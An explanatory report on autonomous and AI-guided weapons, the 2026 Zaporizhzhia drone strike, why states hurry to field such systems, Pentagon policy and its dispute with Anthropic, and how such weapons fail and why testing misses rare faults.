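# Autonomous weapons and accidental war: the pressure to field them, false-flag attacks and the problem of attribution

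## What are autonomous and AI-augmented weapons, and what is accidental escalation?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With an AI-augmented weapon, a person chooses or approves the target, and artificial intelligence (AI) does some other part of the work, such as recognising a vehicle in a video image or steering through the last few hundred metres. Navies have had autonomous weapons of a narrow kind since the 1970s, guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Cheap cameras and small computers have since made it possible for drones to select targets too, and the war between Russia and Ukraine has given both countries strong reasons to develop such drones.

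Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is usually a government's decision, but the fear is that autonomous weapons could lead to escalation without one. A weapon might malfunction, an enemy might deceive it, or someone might stage an attack so that another state is blamed. The victim might then retaliate against a government that had not ordered an attack.

### The steps of an attack

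Before a weapon hits anything, a person or a machine has to find an object, identify it, choose it as the target, approve the strike and carry it out. Guided missiles have long performed the last step by themselves. Weapons differ in which of the earlier steps they leave to a person.

Some warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, as their last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, the radar detects an approaching object, the computer classifies it as a threat based on its speed and course, and the gun fires. No sailor approves the individual shot. The crew approves firing in general when it switches the mode on, and it can still order the gun to hold fire if there is time.

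With the standard AI-guided drone in Ukraine, by contrast, an operator watching a video feed selects the target. Software then tracks it and steers the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming (drowning the radio signal in noise) has cut the link to the operator. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and both armies now use it routinely. One example, from Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, is the Bumblebee, which companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine. Once a person has selected the target, the drone can finish the attack alone.

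On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched a small drone, along with about five others, towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front, without designating a target. As the drone approached, its software chose one, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. The Hindustan Times takes this account from a *New York Times* investigation, which relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage.

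| Step | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Drone with last-mile guidance | Drone that searches an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine | Person | Machine, near a place that a person sets |
| Identify | Machine, by speed and course | Person | Machine, by trained category |
| Choose | Machine | Person | Machine |
| Approve | Crew, in advance, by switching the mode on | Person, for this one target | Operators, in advance, by launching |
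| Strike | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Most of the legal controversy concerns approval in advance. The international lawyer Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the object's legal status and singling out the particular object. Nobody can single out an object before the weapon encounters it, so on Sari's argument a commander cannot fulfil the whole duty when activating the weapon.

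Military writers describe the same differences in terms of a decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must start each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine starts attacks, and a person supervises and can call them off. With a human *out of* the loop, no person starts or supervises the attacks. The last-mile drone has a human in the loop, and the ship's gun has a human on the loop. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which carried no antenna for reaching an operator, had no human in or on the loop.

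These labels are a crude guide to how much control a person has. No one can call back a last-mile drone in its final seconds if its link has failed, and a sailor supervising a gun that fires at a missile seconds away may not have time to intervene. A person can also be in the loop in name only. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, repeats reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza proposed by an AI system named Lavender. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

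### Why states disagree on the definition

The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons, in nearly the same words, as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Other governments use narrower definitions. France has reserved the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation. Probably no weapon now in service meets that definition.

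Agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons is hard partly because autonomy comes in degrees. Transformer cites a 2019 report in which the ICRC conceded that no clear technical line divides automated systems from autonomous ones. Governments' interests are surely a bigger obstacle. The definition determines which weapons any future rule would cover, so a government that owns or is building a system has a reason to prefer wording that excludes it.

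Diplomats have argued over single verbs in the definition of autonomous weapons. They negotiate in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), a United Nations body that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts indiscriminate and excessively injurious arms. The group's chair at one point proposed to cover weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the controversy over whether the definition should also include "identify". An extra verb narrows the definition, because a weapon must then perform every function on the list. It might not cover a gun that selects among objects a person has already identified. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included all three verbs.

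According to an automatic United Nations transcript, shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, the chair interpreted the definition as depending on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it, so a manufacturer cannot exempt a weapon by declaring that it built the weapon for something else. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the machine decides what to hit. The definition still covers a weapon that selects targets within a category. If the Ukrainian account is right, the Zaporizhzhia drone is clearly such a weapon.

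A later United Nations (2026) transcript dates the adoption, by consensus, to 4 September. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. Agreement on the definition involved concessions elsewhere in the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability and traceability. The definition is not yet binding. In November the treaty's members gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument, but News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they did not give themselves a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

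### What was in use by late 2026

Automatic defences on ships and tanks are long established and undisputed, and last-mile guidance now is too. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during 2026, a figure that comes from Ukraine's defence ministry. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry says that a human decides whether to use the technology.

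There is less evidence about drones that search for their own targets. The Zaporizhzhia strike is the best-documented case, because investigators recovered the hardware and could read the code on it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The evidence reached the public largely through one side of the war, as did the evidence about two other Russian drones, the V2U and the MS001, which Ukrainian officials describe in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They say the V2U selects targets autonomously and navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

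Ukraine's Hornet drones are difficult to classify. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites an analyst who told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets. The report leaves open whether a person approves the final dive. Sources in HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* ("Terminators at the front") said that the Ukrainian government forbids AI in the last stage of an attack. That ban seems to conflict with the last-mile guidance that Ukraine's defence ministry advertises, unless the ban covers only the decision to strike.

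The boldest Ukrainian claim comes from the head of the drone manufacturer Aero Center, who said in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten "Terminator" quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut two years earlier. The drones reportedly flew three to five kilometres, lost all contact by design and then attacked whatever their software recognised. Piloted drones sent afterwards reportedly found a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. OKO.press's *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) ("The (dark) future is already here") notes that no footage shows the drones attacking, the manufacturer was not present, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions. The attack may well have happened, but it has not been documented.

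Elsewhere there is more development than confirmed combat use. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones under a single soldier's control, but this has not been independently verified. The US Air Force had received two uncrewed jets for experiments by late September and calls them semi-autonomous. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. However, the department's revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems that act first while people monitor them. One expert told UNN, for its *Without GPS and constant communication*, that a drone flying 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

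### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Kinds of escalation differ in what the people responsible intended. Escalation is *deliberate* when someone chooses it knowing its likely effect. In early 1917, for example, Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war, and gambled that Britain would collapse first.

*Inadvertent* escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Their commanders were largely confident that China would stay out, but China attacked them with a large force.

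*Accidental* escalation follows from an act that no authorised person intended. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London against orders, apparently after losing their way. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began to bomb London on purpose, though historians dispute how much the first events caused the later bombing.

Autonomous weapons blur the line between inadvertent and accidental escalation. Suppose a state sends out armed patrol boats that select their own targets, and one of them sinks a neighbour's coastguard vessel. The government intended the patrol, but nobody intended the sinking. The neighbour sees the same wreck whether or not the software malfunctioned. Any escalation that follows is accidental if the software malfunctioned, and inadvertent if it did what its programmers specified but the government had misjudged what the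 neighbour would tolerate.

### From rivalry to retaliation

The argument that these weapons make accidental war more likely has three steps. First, a government that fears falling behind its rivals shortens testing and gives its machines more authority. Second, a weapon makes a mistake, an enemy deceives it, or somebody uses it while posing as someone else. Third, the victim misjudges who was responsible or why it happened, and retaliates.

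Rivalry is the only link in this chain that is not necessary. Weapons fail without it, so it can only make failures more frequent. The other links are necessary because an error does not lead to escalation if the victim recognises it as an error or chooses to let it pass. If *n* is the number of such incidents in a year, *m* the share that victims misread and *r* the share of misread incidents that they answer with force, then the expected number of mistaken retaliations a year is *n* × *m* × *r*. With invented figures of 50 incidents a year, one in ten misread and one in ten of those answered with force, the expected rate is one mistaken retaliation every two years.

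The formula is useful mainly for showing where it breaks down, because *n*, *m* and *r* are not fixed. In a crisis, more weapons are active, commanders expect the worst and there is less time to check, so all three may rise together, and an average from quiet years would understate the danger. But leaders who have learned that such weapons go astray may be slower to assume that a strike was malicious, which would reduce the danger.

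Whether a victim misreads an attack depends on attribution, which means establishing who made the weapon, who launched it, who ordered the strike and whether the strike was intended. Knowing one of these does not necessarily reveal the others. A drone may be made in one country, launched on the orders of another country's army and hit a building by mistake. If the victim traces the drone only to its manufacturer and blames that country, it will retaliate against the wrong state.

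The Zaporizhzhia wreckage provided different evidence about who launched the drone, whether a pilot was steering it, and what its operators intended. The drone's computer was an Nvidia module that sells from $249. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resale markets do supply it, so the module alone does not point to any particular country. Few people needed it to identify the attacker, since the strike came during a war and 14 km from the front. The missing antenna indicated that no pilot was steering at the moment of impact, but not who had launched the drone. The operators plainly meant to cause an explosion in a city, but the apartment wall seems to have been a miss. Investigators could infer this because the module was unencrypted, which let them read what the software was looking for. Had it been encrypted,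 the wreck would have looked much the same, but the intended target would have been far harder to establish.

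## Why do states hurry to field them?

Some of the pressure to field autonomous weapons comes from the battlefield, where radio links fail, missiles arrive in seconds and armies have more drones than pilots. The rest comes from what each government expects its rivals to do. Some of these pressures give states reason to remove more human control than others do.

### Jamming, speed and numbers

Last-mile guidance overcomes jamming only if the operator has already picked a target. If the enemy breaks the radio link several kilometres earlier, the operator may not yet have seen one, and the army must either lose the drone or let it find a target by itself. Drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The further jammers reach, the more steps of the attack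 an army must delegate to its radio-controlled drones if it wants to keep using them. Armies can instead control drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine also do. No one can jam the cable, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

Navies accepted automatic guns because sailors may not have time to approve each shot against incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that a ship's radar detects 15 km away will arrive in 50 seconds. If 20 such missiles arrive together and a sailor needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the crew can approve only five shots before the missiles hit.

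American officials now apply the same reasoning to larger decisions. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described an interceptor in orbit that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as saying the system would have "an autonomous element". While a ship's gun fires at an object already closing on the ship, the interceptor would probably have to fire before anyone could be sure where the missile was heading. The time pressure is similar, but a mistake would be far more serious.

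The third problem is a shortage of people. A salvo of 1,000 drones needs 1,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 50 if software lets one person supervise 20 drones. Drones can also hold a position that soldiers would otherwise have to hold, as Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Task & Purpose. In the war with Iran, drones costing about $100,000 have destroyed radars worth millions. But a state that is short of pilots can train more, so autonomy is a way to save money rather than a necessity. The saving is also smaller than in this example, because autonomous drones still need a good deal of involvement from pilots, as Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer at the research organisation GovAI, found in a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

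### The security dilemma

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, and other NATO members are having similar debates. One British official told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

The official may be right about the adversaries, but the conclusion follows only if an army fights better without human approval. That is plausible for missile defence but much less obvious for a drone attacking a parked lorry, where taking a few seconds for a person to check the target brings little disadvantage and may prevent a strike on the wrong vehicle. If human approval puts an army at little disadvantage, a state can keep it even when its rival does not.

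Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One state arms itself to be safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up worse off. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Autonomous drones seem to fit the second condition. The same drone can guard a border or attack across it, and an observer cannot tell from outside whether its software needs a human's approval to attack.

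A simple game shows how the dilemma could lead to haste. Two states, A and B, are each developing an autonomous weapon, and each can test it fully or field it early. The numbers are invented and represent only how much each state likes each outcome, with A's payoff first.

| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fields early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by fielding early. If B fields early, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by fielding early. Fielding early is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that it *dominates*. B reasons in the same way, so both field early and each gets 2, when both could have had 3 by testing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would test would still do better by fielding early.

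This result depends on the score of 4 for a state that fields early while the other tests. That score may be much too high, because a weapon that has not been fully tested may miss, hit friendly troops or fail in bad weather. Suppose the score is 2 instead. If A expects B to test, A now does better to test, since it gets 3 by testing and only 2 by fielding early. If A expects B to field early, A still does better to field early too. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both states test and one in which both field early. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

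Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. Testing gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while fielding early gives it 2 whatever B does, so A should test if *p* is above one half. More generally, if a state that fields early while its rival tests gets *x*, with *x* below 3, A should test when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *x*). At *x* = 2.5, *p* must be above two thirds, and at 3 or more, no amount of trust is enough. If an unreliable weapon also does less harm to the rival that waited, so that a state testing alone gets 2.5 instead of 1, testing becomes the better choice even for a state that expects its rival to field early.

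The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how unreliable hastily fielded weapons are, and on whether governments know it. Testing is the main way to find out, so a government that has skipped the tests may believe it is playing the first game when it is playing the second.

The game leaves out a good deal. Real rivals choose repeatedly, so a state can keep testing for as long as its rival does and stop when the rival stops. There are also more than two rivals, and the United States may be reacting to China while China reacts to the United States and India. States can also field a weapon in one role while still testing it in another. Most importantly here, the payoffs do not list the risk of an accidental war separately. Both sides would suffer from such a war, but a government deciding whether to field a weapon early may count only its own losses, and may consider the risk too remote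 to count.

The two-player model also leaves out the competing interests within each state. Manufacturers want contracts, armed services want budgets and politicians want to look strong, and these interests can speed up fielding even if no rival is close behind. Ukraine faces a different choice, because a country fighting an invasion may reasonably prefer an unreliable weapon now to a reliable one next year.

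### What the Pentagon has said and done

The clearest official statement of the fear of moving slowly is a US memorandum on AI strategy, issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. In it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it does what the people responsible for it intend.

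Hegseth also promised to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes testing, evaluation and certification. He used almost the same words in a speech that month, published by the US Air Force's Air University. The wording could mean that testing is itself an obstacle, or that other obstacles are slowing it down. Either way, the memorandum creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which presumably includes many testing rules.

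The memorandum covers all the department's AI, including chatbots for office staff. It does not order anyone to field autonomous weapons, but it includes projects on swarms and on AI agents for managing battles, from planning to the strike. It also claims that the United States is already ahead and must build on its lead. In his Senate testimony, Michael put that lead over China at six to twelve months. This haste fits the first version of the game, in which even a state that is ahead hurries because it benefits from fielding early whatever its rival does.

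Rules on human control are also under review. Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the May hearing, said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive had not been designed for. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries could do and what the United States had learned in Iran. He expected the policy to change more often in future.

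The budget shows a similar ambition. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) was set up in 2025 to find and integrate uncrewed systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a *Guardian* report, gave the increase as 24 per cent, evidently a slip for 24,000 per cent.

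Much of this increase comes from moving existing work under one heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance and training. The better comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems across the department in 2026.

| Comparison | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Increase |
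|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG, whole request | $225.9 million received | $54.6 billion requested | About 240-fold |
| Autonomous systems, whole department | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion requested | Fourfold |
| DAWG, ordinary budget only | $225.9 million received | $1 billion requested | More than fourfold |

Even a fourfold increase assumes that Congress provides the money and that the Pentagon spends it in a year. Only $1 billion of the group's request is in the ordinary budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass a spending bill without the opposition's votes. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called this a gamble. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, pointed out that the Pentagon planned to spread the money over five years. He told Air &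 Space Forces Magazine, for *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, that Congress could provide $10 billion at first without really changing the plan.

The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for the group in its own bill. By mid-October Congress had approved neither the ordinary defence budget nor the separate request, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The request is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not of what it will be able to buy. The Pentagon may still favour autonomous weapons if the money isn't approved. Michael suggested in June that if reconciliation failed, the department might give up some of its most expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones.

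On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He cited slow military procurement and the lessons of Ukraine, where armies have to adapt their systems rapidly as conditions change, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). So part of the hurry is imitation. The Pentagon has seen cheap drones work in other countries' wars and would want them even if China had none. Hegseth also said the military would test the systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat to learn which to expand. Combat is a realistic test, but it reveals a weapon's faults only once the weapon is in use.

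The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command needs legislation to authorise it. But *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a legal analysis in the National Law Review, argues that the president can create the command himself and that only its special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation.

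### The dispute with Anthropic

The same memorandum required officials to write "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. That brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. In terms of the game, he was claiming that a state that fields such weapons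 early and alone gets a payoff well below 4.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws and began to remove Claude from its systems, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

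On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026) expected the full court to hear the case because it had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

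The ruling concerned who may restrict a tool that the military has bought, and left open whether autonomous weapons are reliable. One company's refusal also does little to hold back small drones, since the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a cheap module that anyone can buy, and recognising a propane tank does not take a model like Claude. The dispute matters more for its effect on other suppliers. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so a company that shares its doubts now has a strong reason to keep quiet about them.

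### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia have the most immediate reasons to hurry. Ukraine made uncrewed systems a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. President Zelensky sounded more worried in September 2025, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because it now included AI. The two statements fit the security dilemma, since a government can regret an arms race and still see no safe way to leave it.

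Russia appears to have fielded autonomous targeting on at least a small scale, judging by drones that Ukrainian investigators have taken apart. The drones are better evidence about Russian weapons than Vladimir Putin's famous remark to Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

China's intentions are harder to judge. In its 2019 defence white paper, China described "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon and conceded that its forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. A state that believes it is behind has a reason to hurry, as does one that fears losing its lead. Michael told senators that China was copying American AI models cheaply and removing their safeguards. He may well be right, but he was speaking at a hearing on his own department's priorities, and copying a language model is not the same as fielding a weapon that chooses its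 targets. There is clearer public evidence that Americans fear Chinese autonomous weapons than that China has them.

### Is this an arms race?

Hegseth's memorandum uses the phrase "AI arms race", and Zelensky expressed the same idea in other words. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at the Center for a New American Security, disputed the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve it for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because each is responding to the other. Scharre argued that military AI made up too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. He also considered AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Armies adopt it in logistics, maintenance and intelligence as well as in weapons, and nobody can count it the way they can count battleships.

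The 2027 request weakens Scharre's 2021 point about size, but on the present evidence he is still right about the definition. The $53.6 billion would be about 3.6 per cent of a $1.5 trillion defence request, which is 42 per cent larger than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That growth is abnormal, but most of it would pay for other things, such as missile defence, munitions and fighter aircraft, and Congress had not approved it. An arms race also requires a rival. China publishes no comparable figure for autonomous weapons, so no one outside its government can say whether the two countries' spending on them rises in step.

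Steckler's study gives another reason to doubt that states are racing as fast as they claim. The American military uses AI mostly in narrow tools that help people process data. Steckler attributes AI's slow spread to habits formed in decades of military dominance, slow political and bureaucratic procedures, and a weakened industrial base. The substitutes for Chinese components needed to mass-produce autonomous drones do not yet exist. He expects a total war with a power such as China to lower most of these barriers, but thinks it might then be too late to adapt.

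Steckler still wants the Pentagon to take more industrial and operational risk, but he would modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them. He argues that soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust, so cutting tests could slow adoption, endanger soldiers and lower the threshold for conflict. If he is right, the game exaggerates the conflict between speed and care. He also writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in the war with Iran but did not bring strategic success, which suggests that there is less to gain from going first.

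Even if this competition is an arms race, whether arms races lead to war has long been disputed. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had split the world wars into many separate cases and that his index could register a race when only one side was arming. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) corrected for such problems and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most of the wars had followed no mutual build-up. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) found the association again, but later research found little sign of it after 1945. Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because states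 that expect a war have good reason to arm for it.

These studies bear only indirectly on autonomous weapons. They count disputes and wars between governments, so they cannot show whether a build-up makes malfunctions more likely or harder to recognise. A government can also take a dangerous shortcut without spending more. Removing the operator's approval from a drone that already tracks its target may require only a software change, which would not appear in a defence budget. Scharre rejected the term "arms race" but warned that competition could lead states to take this kind of shortcut with safety.

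## How do these weapons fail, and does haste make failure likelier?

An autonomous weapon can fail without enemy interference. Its software may misread what the camera shows, a programming fault may disrupt its timing, its operators may believe a wrong reading, or parts that work properly on their own may work badly together. A few dozen trials will expose some of these faults, but others can go undetected through thousands, so haste increases the risk of missing some faults more than others.

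### Kinds of failure

Software that recognises targets learns from example images and works best on images like them. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile in pictures taken at a slant. When it received pictures from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about a quarter of the time. According to Defense One, the program's own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. The overconfidence is probably worse than the low accuracy, because programming a weapon to hold fire when its confidence is low does not prevent errors made with high confidence.

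Changes much smaller than snow, smoke or camouflage can also lower accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for a standard image-recognition test, following the original method as closely as they could. The programs they tried scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Larger models have since become better at handling such changes, but a cheap module like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone cannot run the largest of them.

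Weapons can fail because of ordinary programming faults, with or without AI. On 25 February 1991 an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic cannot store exactly, so a rounding error grew for as long as the computer ran. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 1992 that the designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours before it moved.

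Pentagon programmers now use AI to write some of their code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September, they have had to treat that code as unverified and get a person's approval for any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. These rules are sensible, but a human reviewer could easily have approved the code for the Patriot's clock, because its error was harmless until the computer had been running for many hours.

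People also make mistakes by accepting a machine's answer too readily, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to follow it. Training may therefore help, although the study did not test people in combat.

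The sociologist Charles Perrow explained a fourth kind of failure in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will occasionally have accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity) and events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

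In September 2020, an MQ-9A, a large remotely piloted drone, was rolling down the runway after landing at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second MQ-9A on the same radio frequency. The first drone lost its satellite link, turned left out of control, ran off the runway and was catastrophically damaged, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. The accident could have happened without a fault in either drone, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

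Other scholars have replied to Perrow that some organisations run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. Aircraft carrier crews, for example, rehearse constantly, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the record of American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow because the record contained many near misses, but none of them led to a nuclear war, which gives the other view some support. A single drone that recognises propane tanks is fairly simple by Perrow's standard. A few hundred drones that share target data with an air-defence network are much closer to the complex systems he described, and machines that react to an enemy's machines are closer still.

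### Why rare failures escape testing

Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction *p* of its launches. The probability that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, testers usually take the largest plausible *p* to be the one that would give such a run a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

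| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 launches at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | About 950 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 launches takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even a weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 is not safe in large numbers. Over 10,000 launches, it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once, because the probability that every launch goes well is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent.

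No army will test-fly a large missile 30,000 times, and few would do so with a drone. Engineers also test components separately, study the design and run millions of simulated flights. These methods can justify more confidence than the table suggests, but a simulation covers only the conditions its programmers thought of. The Patriot's programmers had not thought of a battery running for 100 hours.

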